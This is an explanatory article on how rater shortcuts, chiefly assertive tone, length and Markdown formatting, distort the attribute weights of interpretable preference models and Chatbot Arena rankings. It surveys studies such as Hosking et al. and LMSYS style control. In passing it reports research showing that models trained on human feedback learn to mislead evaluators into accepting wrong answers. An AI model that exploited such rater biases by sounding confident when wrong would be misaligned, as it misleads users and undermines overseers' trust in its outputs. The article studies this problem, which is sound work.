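# How rater shortcuts such as assertiveness and formatting distort preference attribute weights

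## What an attribute weight is and how people read it

Companies that build AI chat assistants train them partly on human choices between answers. A rater, who may be a paid annotator or a user voting on a public website, reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that gives any new answer a single score, and then train the assistant towards answers that score highly. An interpretable preference model predicts the same choices in a way that a person can follow. It scores each answer on a few named attributes, such as factuality, detail or length, and gives each attribute a weight, which is how much a higher score on that attribute raises the predicted chance that the answer wins. Raters do not always notice the things they care about, but researchers often treat a list of these weights as a list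 of what people care about.

Suppose someone asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth. One answer reads "Exactly twelve minutes." The other reads "I think it is a little over eight minutes, though it varies slightly over the year." The second answer is right, but a rater who does not know the figure and does not look it up votes for the first. The rater may like firm or short answers, or may care most about accuracy and have taken the firm tone as a sign of it. The vote would look the same in the data if the rater were indifferent to the truth.

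### Votes and attributes

Each record in a pairwise preference dataset holds a question, two answers and a mark for the one the rater chose. Anthropic collected one widely used public dataset, HH-RLHF, to train a helpful and harmless assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers from the job platforms MTurk and Upwork chatted with a language model about anything they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one. (For a separate part of the dataset, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.) The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them use their own idea of helpfulness and did not expect much fact-checking. The workers' choices agreed with the researchers'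 own about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. The team dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight, regardless of how strong the preference was.

A reward model trained on such records may predict votes well, but its single score doesn't show the reasons for them. Those reasons are hard to identify partly because two answers nearly always differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates this with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. Most people would explain the choice by small classes or the liberal arts, and nobody would explain it by alphabetical order. A standard statistical model, however, treats every difference as an equally plausible reason. Restricting the model to a short list of sensible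 attributes rules out alphabetical order from the start and lets a developer inspect the weights and object to any of them.

### The compositional preference model

The method goes back to *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023), by Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, who wanted a more robust reward model. An ordinary reward model can learn accidental patterns in its training votes, and an assistant trained against it then exploits those patterns. Their model is less able to fit such patterns because it has only fourteen adjustable numbers, compared with three billion parameters in the reward model they tested it against.

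They first chose thirteen attributes by hand: helpfulness, specificity, grasp of the user's intent, factuality, ease of understanding, relevance, readability, sufficient detail, bias, repetition, excessive length, failure to consider the user's context, and failure to consider individual preferences. The answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) was the fourteenth input.

A language model then scored every answer on every attribute, with no human scoring at this stage. For factuality, it was instructed to judge whether the reply "is factually correct", from 1 (egregiously incorrect) to 10 (fully correct), and to output only the number. On the bias scale, 10 means no bias at all, so a positive weight on "biased" means that raters tended to choose answers the model scored as less biased.

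Next, Go and colleagues rescaled each attribute to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training data. A factuality score of 1.7 therefore means 1.7 standard deviations above the average answer, and one can compare weights on attributes whose raw scores spread differently. Finally they subtracted one answer's scores from the other's and fitted a logistic regression, a standard tool for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the differences. They drew 20,000 single-turn comparisons from HH-RLHF for this work. The fitted model has the form

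P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + w₁₄(a₁₄ − b₁₄) )

where a and b are the standardised scores of the two answers, w stands for the attribute weights, and sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952 that also underlies ordinary reward models. Only differences enter the sum, so anything the two answers have in common cancels out.

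If two answers match on everything except that A scores one standard deviation higher on an attribute with a weight of 0.5, the sum is 0.5. Raising e to that power gives odds of about 1.65 to 1 in favour of A, and dividing 1.65 by 2.65 gives a win probability of 62%. A gap of two standard deviations gives odds of 2.72 to 1, or 73%. Because the weight acts on the odds, its effect in percentage points depends on A's starting chances. If the other attributes already put those at 80%, a one-standard-deviation gap raises them only to about 87%.

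The published weights on HH-RLHF are much smaller than 0.5. Go and colleagues ran the procedure twice, once with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the scoring model and once with Flan-T5-XL, a smaller open model from Google. The table gives six of the fourteen weights.

| Attribute | Weight with GPT-3.5 as scorer | Weight with Flan-T5 as scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
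| Factuality | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Readability | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length in tokens | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Takes the user's context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Helpfulness, enough detail and factuality have the largest weights when GPT-3.5 does the scoring. If two answers are otherwise equal, scoring one standard deviation higher on helpfulness gives an answer a 56% chance of winning, and scoring one standard deviation higher on factuality gives it 55%. Gaps on several attributes can add up to a larger effect. Go and colleagues print the scores for two answers about the Mona Lisa, one crediting Leonardo da Vinci and the other a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" of the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 gave both answers the same score for detail, but scored the correct one 1.41 standard deviations higher on factuality and 1.05 higher on helpfulness. If we also count the gaps in readability and attention to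 context, and treat the answers as equal on everything else, the weights give the correct answer a 68% chance of winning.

Helpfulness unsurprisingly ranks first, since raters were asked to pick the more helpful answer. The attributes also overlap. "Enough detail" is short for "provides enough detail to be helpful", and Go and colleagues found mostly positive correlations among the attributes. When two attributes rise and fall together, a regression can shift weight from one to the other and predict almost as well.

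Both columns of the table are based on votes from the same dataset, so the differences between them don't come from raters changing their minds. Go and colleagues consider the order of the weights generally consistent between the two scorers, with a few exceptions, but those exceptions are large. Helpfulness drops from first place to almost zero, and readability changes sign. Still, two different sets of weights can both be useful for choosing answers. When each model picked the best of 16 answers, Claude 2, standing in for human judges, preferred the pick to a randomly chosen answer 81% of the time for the GPT-3.5 version and 74% for the Flan-T5 version, compared with 59% for the ordinary reward model.

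*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) later expanded the method. It turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should behave, into 329 scoring criteria. The experiments used 89 of these and still combined the scores as a weighted sum. The weights, however, come from AI feedback. The same language model scored the answers and ranked them, with the constitution as its guide.

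### Three readings of a weight

People can read a weight of 0.187 on factuality in three ways. On the predictive reading, factuality scores help predict the vote. On the causal reading, making an answer more factual while changing nothing else would win it more votes. On the value reading, people care about factuality, and the weight measures how much they care about it relative to the other attributes.

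Go and colleagues write that a coefficient "indicates the importance of the feature c for predicting human preference judgements". One can test such a claim by predicting votes that the model has not seen. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, fitted a similar regression to seven feedback datasets, using attributes they discovered from the data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the attributes scored 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766. The attributes thus capture much of what can be predicted about these votes. But an attribute can get its weight merely because it correlates with whatever actually influences the raters.

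Elsewhere Go and colleagues describe the attributes as characteristics that underlie the judgements, which is closer to a causal claim. Movva and colleagues are more careful, and say in a footnote that they cannot be sure their attributes affect the raters' choices at all. They report that on HH-RLHF, with length held constant, an answer that expresses uncertainty or deflects the question wins 14 percentage points less often. That fits the vote for twelve minutes rather well, although their attribute combines honest doubt with evasion, and they had filtered out questions with objectively correct answers.

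Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, identify when a pattern in votes does have a causal meaning. There must be no confounder, which in their setting is a hidden factor that influences both which answers a rater sees and which one the rater picks. In their example, medical experts ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do, so the pooled votes mix the effect of the jargon with the effect of the rater's expertise. The data must also contain every combination of attributes. If questions about work always receive formal replies, collecting more votes cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the tone.

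A model built on named attributes also requires that those attributes capture everything in an answer that sways the rater. Go and colleagues' thirteen attributes are unlikely to do this. Their list omits assertiveness, meaning how confidently an answer is worded, whether or not it is correct. If confident wording wins votes, the effect must either appear in the weights of other attributes or go unrecorded.

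Some papers interpret attribute weights as what people value, with little argument. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) models votes in 45 Reddit communities with 19 attributes and reports that scholarly communities prioritise verbosity while conflict-oriented ones value sarcasm. In r/AskHistorians, where verbosity is among the most important attributes, its correlation with the votes was 0.12. Readers there may well want careful research, which takes space, rather than length itself. Li and colleagues warn that practitioners may mistake the attributes for objective truths.

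Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim on much less evidence in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. They write that their model reveals "which evaluation dimensions humans value most". They measure importance as one minus a p-value, which reflects the strength of the evidence that an attribute has any effect but is a poor guide to the size of that effect. The "human" scores came from a language model that played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive.

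Even a proven causal effect would not be enough to support the value reading. The rater must also have perceived the attribute correctly, and the choice must express something the rater would stand by. Even if an experiment proved that confident wording wins votes, the rater who chose twelve minutes would still probably take the vote back on learning the true figure. Raters often miss errors in confident answers, so a low weight on factuality can come from people who care a great deal about the truth but could not tell what was true. Wojtowicz and colleagues treat this as part of what economists have called the inversion problem, in which working back from behaviour to what a person wants requires separating intentions from habits, biases and noise.

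Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they would like to hear. Gaebler and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, rank answers with that constitution as its guide, and the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. The weight was near zero for a second model and negative for a third. The judge was a machine, so the result is not evidence about human raters. But it shows that fitted weights can reverse a priority the judge was instructed to apply, and anyone who inferred the constitution's values from Gemma's weights would have wrongly concluded that it favors sycophancy.

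*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the value reading to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can infer people's values from their behaviour. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) objects that preferences adapt to circumstances and are therefore a poor guide to what people really want or deserve. Gabriel also sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what AI systems do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues more broadly against treating human preferences as the basis of alignment.

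Gabriel grants that behaviour is at least accessible and well studied. Li and colleagues add that people who know they are giving an opinion may choose a respectable answer, such as a nature documentary, over the reality show they would actually watch. This is a fair reason to trust behaviour over declared opinions in matters of taste, but it gives little support to the vote for twelve minutes, because that vote rested on a false belief.

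## Why raters miss factual errors in assertive answers

Raters notice an answer's tone as they read it, but to find out whether the answer is true, they have to search for sources and weigh them. A long answer may contain a dozen statements to check. Checking takes a few seconds for the question about sunlight but can take hours for a claim in a research report.

Few raters have that much time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that public comparison votes often come from untrained, anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an assistant on human choices.) Paid raters work fast too. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid raters 60 pence to look for errors in a pair of answers, and the median rater earned more than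 £13 an hour, which means spending under three minutes on each pair. In that time the rater had to read the prompt and both answers, check each answer for at least seven kinds of error and, as instructed, look up the facts on Google or Wikipedia. A rater who looked everything up would have earned much less per hour.

### The confidence heuristic

When a statement is hard to check, people often judge it by how sure the speaker sounds. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, and among people it is usually sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, explain it with two friends choosing a restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both places, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably argue for her choice more firmly than Ben argues for his, and it makes sense for Ben to give in even if she never mentions her sister. This works because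 people's confidence generally matches their knowledge, and because Ava and Ben both want a good dinner. A used-car dealer who sounds certain is less persuasive because the buyer knows their interests differ.

Pulford and colleagues tested the idea by giving pairs of students the same nine photographs and giving each student a police-style composite picture of a suspect. One student's composite closely resembled one of the photographs, the target, while the other's resembled none of them. In a pilot, people working alone with a good likeness picked the target 73% of the time, compared with 7% for people with a poor one, and they felt far more confident when they did. The pairs could talk but could not show each other their pictures. As predicted, the student with the better evidence tended to be more confident and to win the other over. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the effect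 was about as strong when pairs typed messages as when they met face to face, although the researchers had expected facial expressions and tone of voice to help. The effect can therefore arise from wording alone, which is all that a rater gets from a chatbot.

People also reward confidence that goes beyond what the speaker knows. When college students compared two financial advisers who forecast the same shares, two thirds preferred to hire the overconfident one, who made bolder forecasts, according to Wake Forest University (2001). Price and Stone (2004) attribute such choices to an assumption that the more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

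For answers from a language model, that assumption is only slightly better than a coin toss. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that the tested models expressed no doubt in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They did hedge more often when they were wrong (25% of answers) than when they were right (11%). But someone shown one wrong and one right answer would pick out the wrong one only about 56% of the time by judging how sure each sounded.

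Pulford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people trusted confident advisers less after learning how often they were wrong. Raters of AI answers are seldom told afterwards which answers were true. Even with feedback, people adjust slowly. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play 50 rounds of a trivia game, deciding each round whether to rely on an AI assistant's answer and then learning how they had done. In one version, five of the assistant's confident answers in the first 20 rounds were wrong. Over those rounds, players relied on 81% of the confident answers, although only 66% were correct. In the remaining rounds the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, but these players still made the right decision only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for players whose assistant had begun by hedging correct answers.

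### Which errors lower a quality score

Hosking and colleagues ran two studies of AI answers. In the first, they collected 900 outputs from four language models and from human-written references. The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or a how-to guide. One group of raters marked whether each output contained any of ten errors:

- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
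- overstepping what a chatbot can do
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring formatting or length requirements
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misreporting something in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

A different group scored the same outputs for overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then predicted the quality scores from the error marks with a Lasso regression, which shrinks every weight towards zero and drops those that add little. Each weight estimates how far the score falls when an output contains that error. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The regression dropped four error types, but each occurred in under 1% of outputs, too few to show whether raters minded them.

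Raters also agreed less about factuality than about refusal, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can recognize a refusal by reading the answer, but two raters will both notice a wrong date only if each knows the right one or looks it up.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored these below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly everyone was paying attention. They correctly marked the misplaced outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory. An accurate description of a kettle is still accurate when the prompt is about a toaster, and raters had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the request.

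Hosking and colleagues suspect that a rater's first impression of an answer influences later judgements, so that an answer the rater already dislikes seems more likely to contain errors. A more innocent explanation is that some raters took the description of the kettle as a false statement about the toaster. In either case, a human factuality rating reflects more than factual accuracy, and part of its link with overall quality may come from the rater's general opinion of the answer.

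The form of the questionnaire also affected the scores. Raters who looked for errors gave an overall score afterwards, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a rater who has just checked for certain errors gives them more importance. Some of the increase may also arise because the same person supplied both the error marks and the score, and a bad first impression would worsen both. Still, two groups recruited in the same way and shown the same outputs would have produced different attribute weights.

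The low weight on factuality may therefore reflect errors that raters missed rather than errors they noticed but considered minor. If one rater in four spots a mistake and takes off two points, the average loss is half a point, the same as if all four had spotted it and taken off half a point each. The first study can't distinguish these cases. Raters who gave only an overall score weren't told to look anything up, and the priming result suggests that some errors might have counted for more if they had checked. For stronger evidence, we need to know how many errors the answers contained.

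### Changing the tone of the answers

The second study estimated this using 1,500 outputs from five models, the four from the first study plus Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Before some of the prompts, the researchers inserted an instruction hidden from the raters. One version told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to be authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Two more asked for simple language, as if for a child, or for complex and technical language. One group of raters scored quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each output was. The instructions changed assertiveness and complexity as intended, although the two overlapped, and raters tended to find simply worded answers less assertive.

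Telling a model to sound like an expert might change how many mistakes it makes, so the three authors checked a subset of 300 outputs for each error type themselves. The table compares the share of outputs in which the raters and the authors each found an error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistency, raters | Inconsistency, authors |
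|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The raters found fewer factual errors than the authors in every row. The gap was widest for assertive outputs, where the authors found errors in about one in four and the raters in about one in 45. The raters reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in baseline outputs, while the authors reported fewer. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious outputs were more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. Ranking the cautious, baseline and assertive outputs by the factual errors raters found gives the reverse of the authors' order.

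Complex language had no such effect on how raters judged factual errors. They reported errors about equally often in simple and complex outputs, and the authors found somewhat fewer in the complex ones.

Raters' own impressions of assertiveness show the same pattern as the hidden instructions. The more assertive an output seemed, the fewer errors raters marked in it, whether or not the model was instructed about tone. Assertiveness also correlated with higher quality scores, at 0.68 compared with 0.53 for complexity.

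Hosking and colleagues also looked at whether training on human feedback makes models more assertive. At a given level of quality, raters found Llama 2 the most assertive model and Cohere's Command 52B the least. Meta had trained Llama 2 by scoring answers the model generated during training, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores. The researchers call this preliminary evidence that training on human feedback raises assertiveness faster than quality. The comparison is only suggestive, because the models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, but it does show that an answer can score well without sounding as assertive.

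### How far to trust the result

The authors acted as their own experts, knowing what they hoped to find, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. They also checked only 300 outputs across five conditions, or about 60 each. The percentages in the table match 14 factual errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones. The difference between the error rates that raters and authors reported was about 17 percentage points larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones, with a margin of error of roughly 15 points. So it is fairly likely that assertiveness makes raters miss more errors, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. It is much more certain that raters reported far fewer errors than the authors, since this holds in every condition.

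The low figures for raters partly reflect how the researchers combined the marks. About four raters marked each output and the majority decided, so an output still counted as correct if only one rater noticed a mistake. Agreement on factuality was only 0.64, so this probably happened often, and individual raters probably caught more mistakes than the table suggests.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked how to make sloe gin, the assertive version of Command 52B gave a recipe. The cautious version gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater might have preferred the assertive answer because it answered the question. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers dropped these refusals, which may have removed the hardest questions from the cautious group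 and made it look more accurate. A cleaner test would use counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer with the same facts but different wording.

The correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality scores is the weakest evidence. As Hosking and colleagues point out, assertive wording may raise the quality score, or a good answer may come across as more assertive. The questionnaire's wording made the second possibility more likely, because raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and a persuasive answer is close to being a good one by definition.

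The models date from 2023, and current models make fewer simple mistakes. This could make the raters' task easier because there are fewer errors to catch, or harder because the remaining errors are more difficult to spot.

### How often raters catch errors

A later study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tested raters on about the easiest version of the task. Raters saw one sentence at a time from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, and had only to decide whether it was accurate, using the web if they wished. The 475 participants judged about 25 sentences an hour. They spent more than two minutes on each, nearly as long as Hosking's raters spent on two whole outputs. Their individual verdicts matched those of specially trained fact-checkers 75.1% of the time. True sentences that raters wrongly rejected also lower this figure, so it is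 not the share of errors caught.

The same pool of raters improved with practice, and their accuracy without assistance rose to 82.7% in a later round. They also worked at about half the earlier pace in that round, which may explain some of the gain.

Bonuses for accuracy helped less. For 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker had been unsure, Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus worth as much as their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain was clearer on the sentences the AI had got wrong, from 61.4% to 67.1%. So laziness is at most part of the explanation, and many of these raters seem to have lacked the skill or background to judge the sentences correctly even when they had a reason to try.

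AI assistance had mixed effects on raters' accuracy on the same 280 sentences. When raters could see the AI's search results and quotations, their accuracy rose to 73.3%. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no reliable gain overall. Among the practised raters, the quotations no longer made a difference, and the full display with a verdict and a confidence level lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. Showing raters a fact-checking tool's verdict can evidently mislead them, much as a confident answer can.

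Wen and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong answers as right. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Before the models were trained on human feedback, evaluators accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. After training, they accepted between 48% and 70%. On the reading task, where one of two options was correct, evaluators guessing at random would have accepted 50%.

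Even experts miss factual errors in subjects they know well. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in fields where each had published as first author. The specialists chose the reports they felt surest about, and knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. A quarter of the claims they saw were test claims with known answers, and the researchers had planted errors in four-fifths of these. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, so they must have misjudged between about a quarter and a half of the planted errors. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 80% on the test claims, but would have failed on the genuine claims around them.

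The specialists did much better when they reviewed evidence that AI checkers had gathered. After four rounds, with better checkers each time, their accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. Having already thought about the claims must have helped them. But the result suggests that they scored low at first largely because finding evidence is laborious, and that experts can weigh evidence well once they have it.

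These three experiments confirm that raters miss many errors even with time, money, tools or expertise, but none of them varied how assertive an answer sounded. The evidence that an assertive tone makes raters miss more still comes mainly from the small samples of 2023 and the older research on advisers.

### Do raters dislike expressed doubt?

Cautious outputs received the lowest quality scores in Hosking's second study, while assertive ones scored only slightly above the baseline. Raters thus seem to penalize caution more than they reward assertiveness.

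Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in four public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, although one of the four consists of synthetic comparisons. They searched the texts for hedges such as "I think" or "maybe" and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

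These differences are small, and some of the penalty for hedging may be fair. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the hedged answers were right 32% of the time and the emphatic ones 53%, so a rater with perfect knowledge would also reject hedged answers more often. Some of the penalty that Movva and colleagues found on HH-RLHF may be fair for the same reason.

The phrasing of the doubt probably matters as well. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or who called one event more likely than another. Most even preferred the latter advisers when they had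 to choose, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, although participants disliked a "probably" from an adviser who otherwise seemed confident. The advice concerned forecasts, where nobody can expect certainty, and people may be less tolerant of a range when the question has a known answer. Still, raters may object more to a speaker who seems unsure than to uncertainty itself. In the correct answer about sunlight, "I think" may have lost more votes than the remark that the time varies over the year.

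Models that score answers have a similar bias. Zhou and colleagues had a public reward model trained on the four datasets score the opening words of answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that the bias is still common in reward models, and argues that a capable reward model should prefer a wrong answer with a hedge to the same wrong answer without one. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that language models acting as judges also penalise hedges severely.

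Plain statements did best in that test, and people treat them as confident too. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw only the beginning of an answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. They relied on plain openings almost 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, and on hedged openings only about 10% of the time. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) extended this work to French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English translation, perhaps because Japanese speakers routinely hedge more. Both experiments measured reliance, not preference votes, but they suggest that an attribute that detects assertiveness by words such as "definitely" would miss most of the answers that readers take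 to be confident.

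## How length and formatting affect votes and reward models

The longer answer usually wins, although in the example about sunlight the shorter answer, "Exactly twelve minutes", won. Length and formatting are easier to study than tone because a program can count words, headings and bullet points, so researchers have measured their effects on many more votes.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, measured the effects of length and formatting in MultiPref, a public dataset that records which rater made each choice. They used 30,847 judgments by 227 raters, leaving out ties. They counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and as formatted if it contained Markdown, the symbols that a chat window displays as headings, bold type or lists. Raters preferred long answers to shorter ones 73% of the time, and formatted answers to plain ones at almost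 the same rate. Long answers probably also contain more formatting, so the two advantages overlap and we can't simply add them. Still, each is far larger than the penalty for hedging that Zhou and colleagues found.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a public website where visitors put a question to two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model a strength score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. In 2024 the results puzzled LMSYS, the group that ran the site. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked near the top, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' impressions suggested.

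LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features of the answers to the formula:

P(A's answer wins) = sigmoid( s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Here s is a model's strength, each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, and γ is the weight on that feature. The four features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. This is a small, interpretable preference model in which s covers everything else that makes a model's answers good or bad.

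LMSYS used relative differences, dividing the gap between the two answers' values for each feature by the sum of those values. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 scores 0.02 on length, while 40 against 20 scores 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The group then normalised these differences to make the weights comparable, and fitted the model with different sets of features.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
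|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight. If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer whose length relative to its rival's is one standard deviation above average has a 56% chance of beating an answer from an equally strong model.

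The weight on lists more than triples when length is left out of the regression, even though both rows use the same votes from the same voters. Longer answers tend to contain more list items, so without a length term, the weight on lists includes some of the effect of length. Someone who saw only the second row would greatly overestimate how much these voters care about lists.

Style control changed the ranking considerably. The table shows some of the changes for all questions and for a subset of hard ones. Models can share a rank.

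| Model | All questions, before | After | Hard questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

Formatting affected some ranks more than its small weights suggest. In the ranking for all questions, controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. A small weight can have a large effect on a model's rank if the model uses less formatting than its rivals in nearly every answer. When length isn't controlled for, the formatting weights also include some of its effect.

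In April 2025 LMArena tested emojis and emotional tone as further features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that a very positive answer beat a neutral one 64% of the time. But the weight on very positive tone was only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length, and the weight on emojis was close to zero. Adjusting for these features lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

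In late October 2026, Arena's default text ranking was style-controlled, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also includes style control for a rival leaderboard. But in August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary ranking for models that search the web because, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected those votes differently and needed separate study.

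In May 2026 Arena added two more corrections for votes that it collects by turning an ordinary chat into a contest between two models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Few people would object to correcting for position, since it has no bearing on an answer's quality, but correcting for length is harder to justify because a longer answer may be better.

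### Whether longer answers deserve to win

LMSYS acknowledges this problem. When a model works through a reasoning question step by step, its answer is longer and more likely to be correct. A voter who prefers that answer may have checked the reasoning or only been impressed by the amount of text.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate length from quality in legal work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write documents for 30 tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or preparing questions for jurors. They asked for excellent, good or intermediate work, as judged by six qualities including precision, completeness and nuance. When 51 practising lawyers compared the documents in pairs, they chose the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. But the document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and the excellent versions were typically twice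 as long as the intermediate ones.

The researchers then brought back 12 of the lawyers and had them rejudge 300 pairs, this time with the lesser document as the longer one. The excellent document stayed the same, and Claude wrote a new version of the lesser one that was as far above the excellent document's length as the old version had been below it. If the excellent document had 2,000 words and the lesser one 1,200, the new version had about 2,800. The excellent document won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time and 43.7% the second time.

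To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Call the effect of length L and the effect of everything else Q, both in percentage points:

50 + Q + L = 70.3
50 + Q − L = 43.7

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3, so Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the 20.3 points by which the excellent document beat chance. If both documents had been the same length, the excellent one would have won about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the 95% interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%.

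Yang and colleagues decline to call this bias. Good legal work often needs space to cover unusual cases and competing interpretations. The new documents may also have differed in more than length, since a model required to write 2,800 words instead of 1,200 may add useful analysis. In that case, the excellent document lost votes to a rival that had improved. The 66% figure overstates the effect of length if the extra words improved the document and understates it if they made the document worse.

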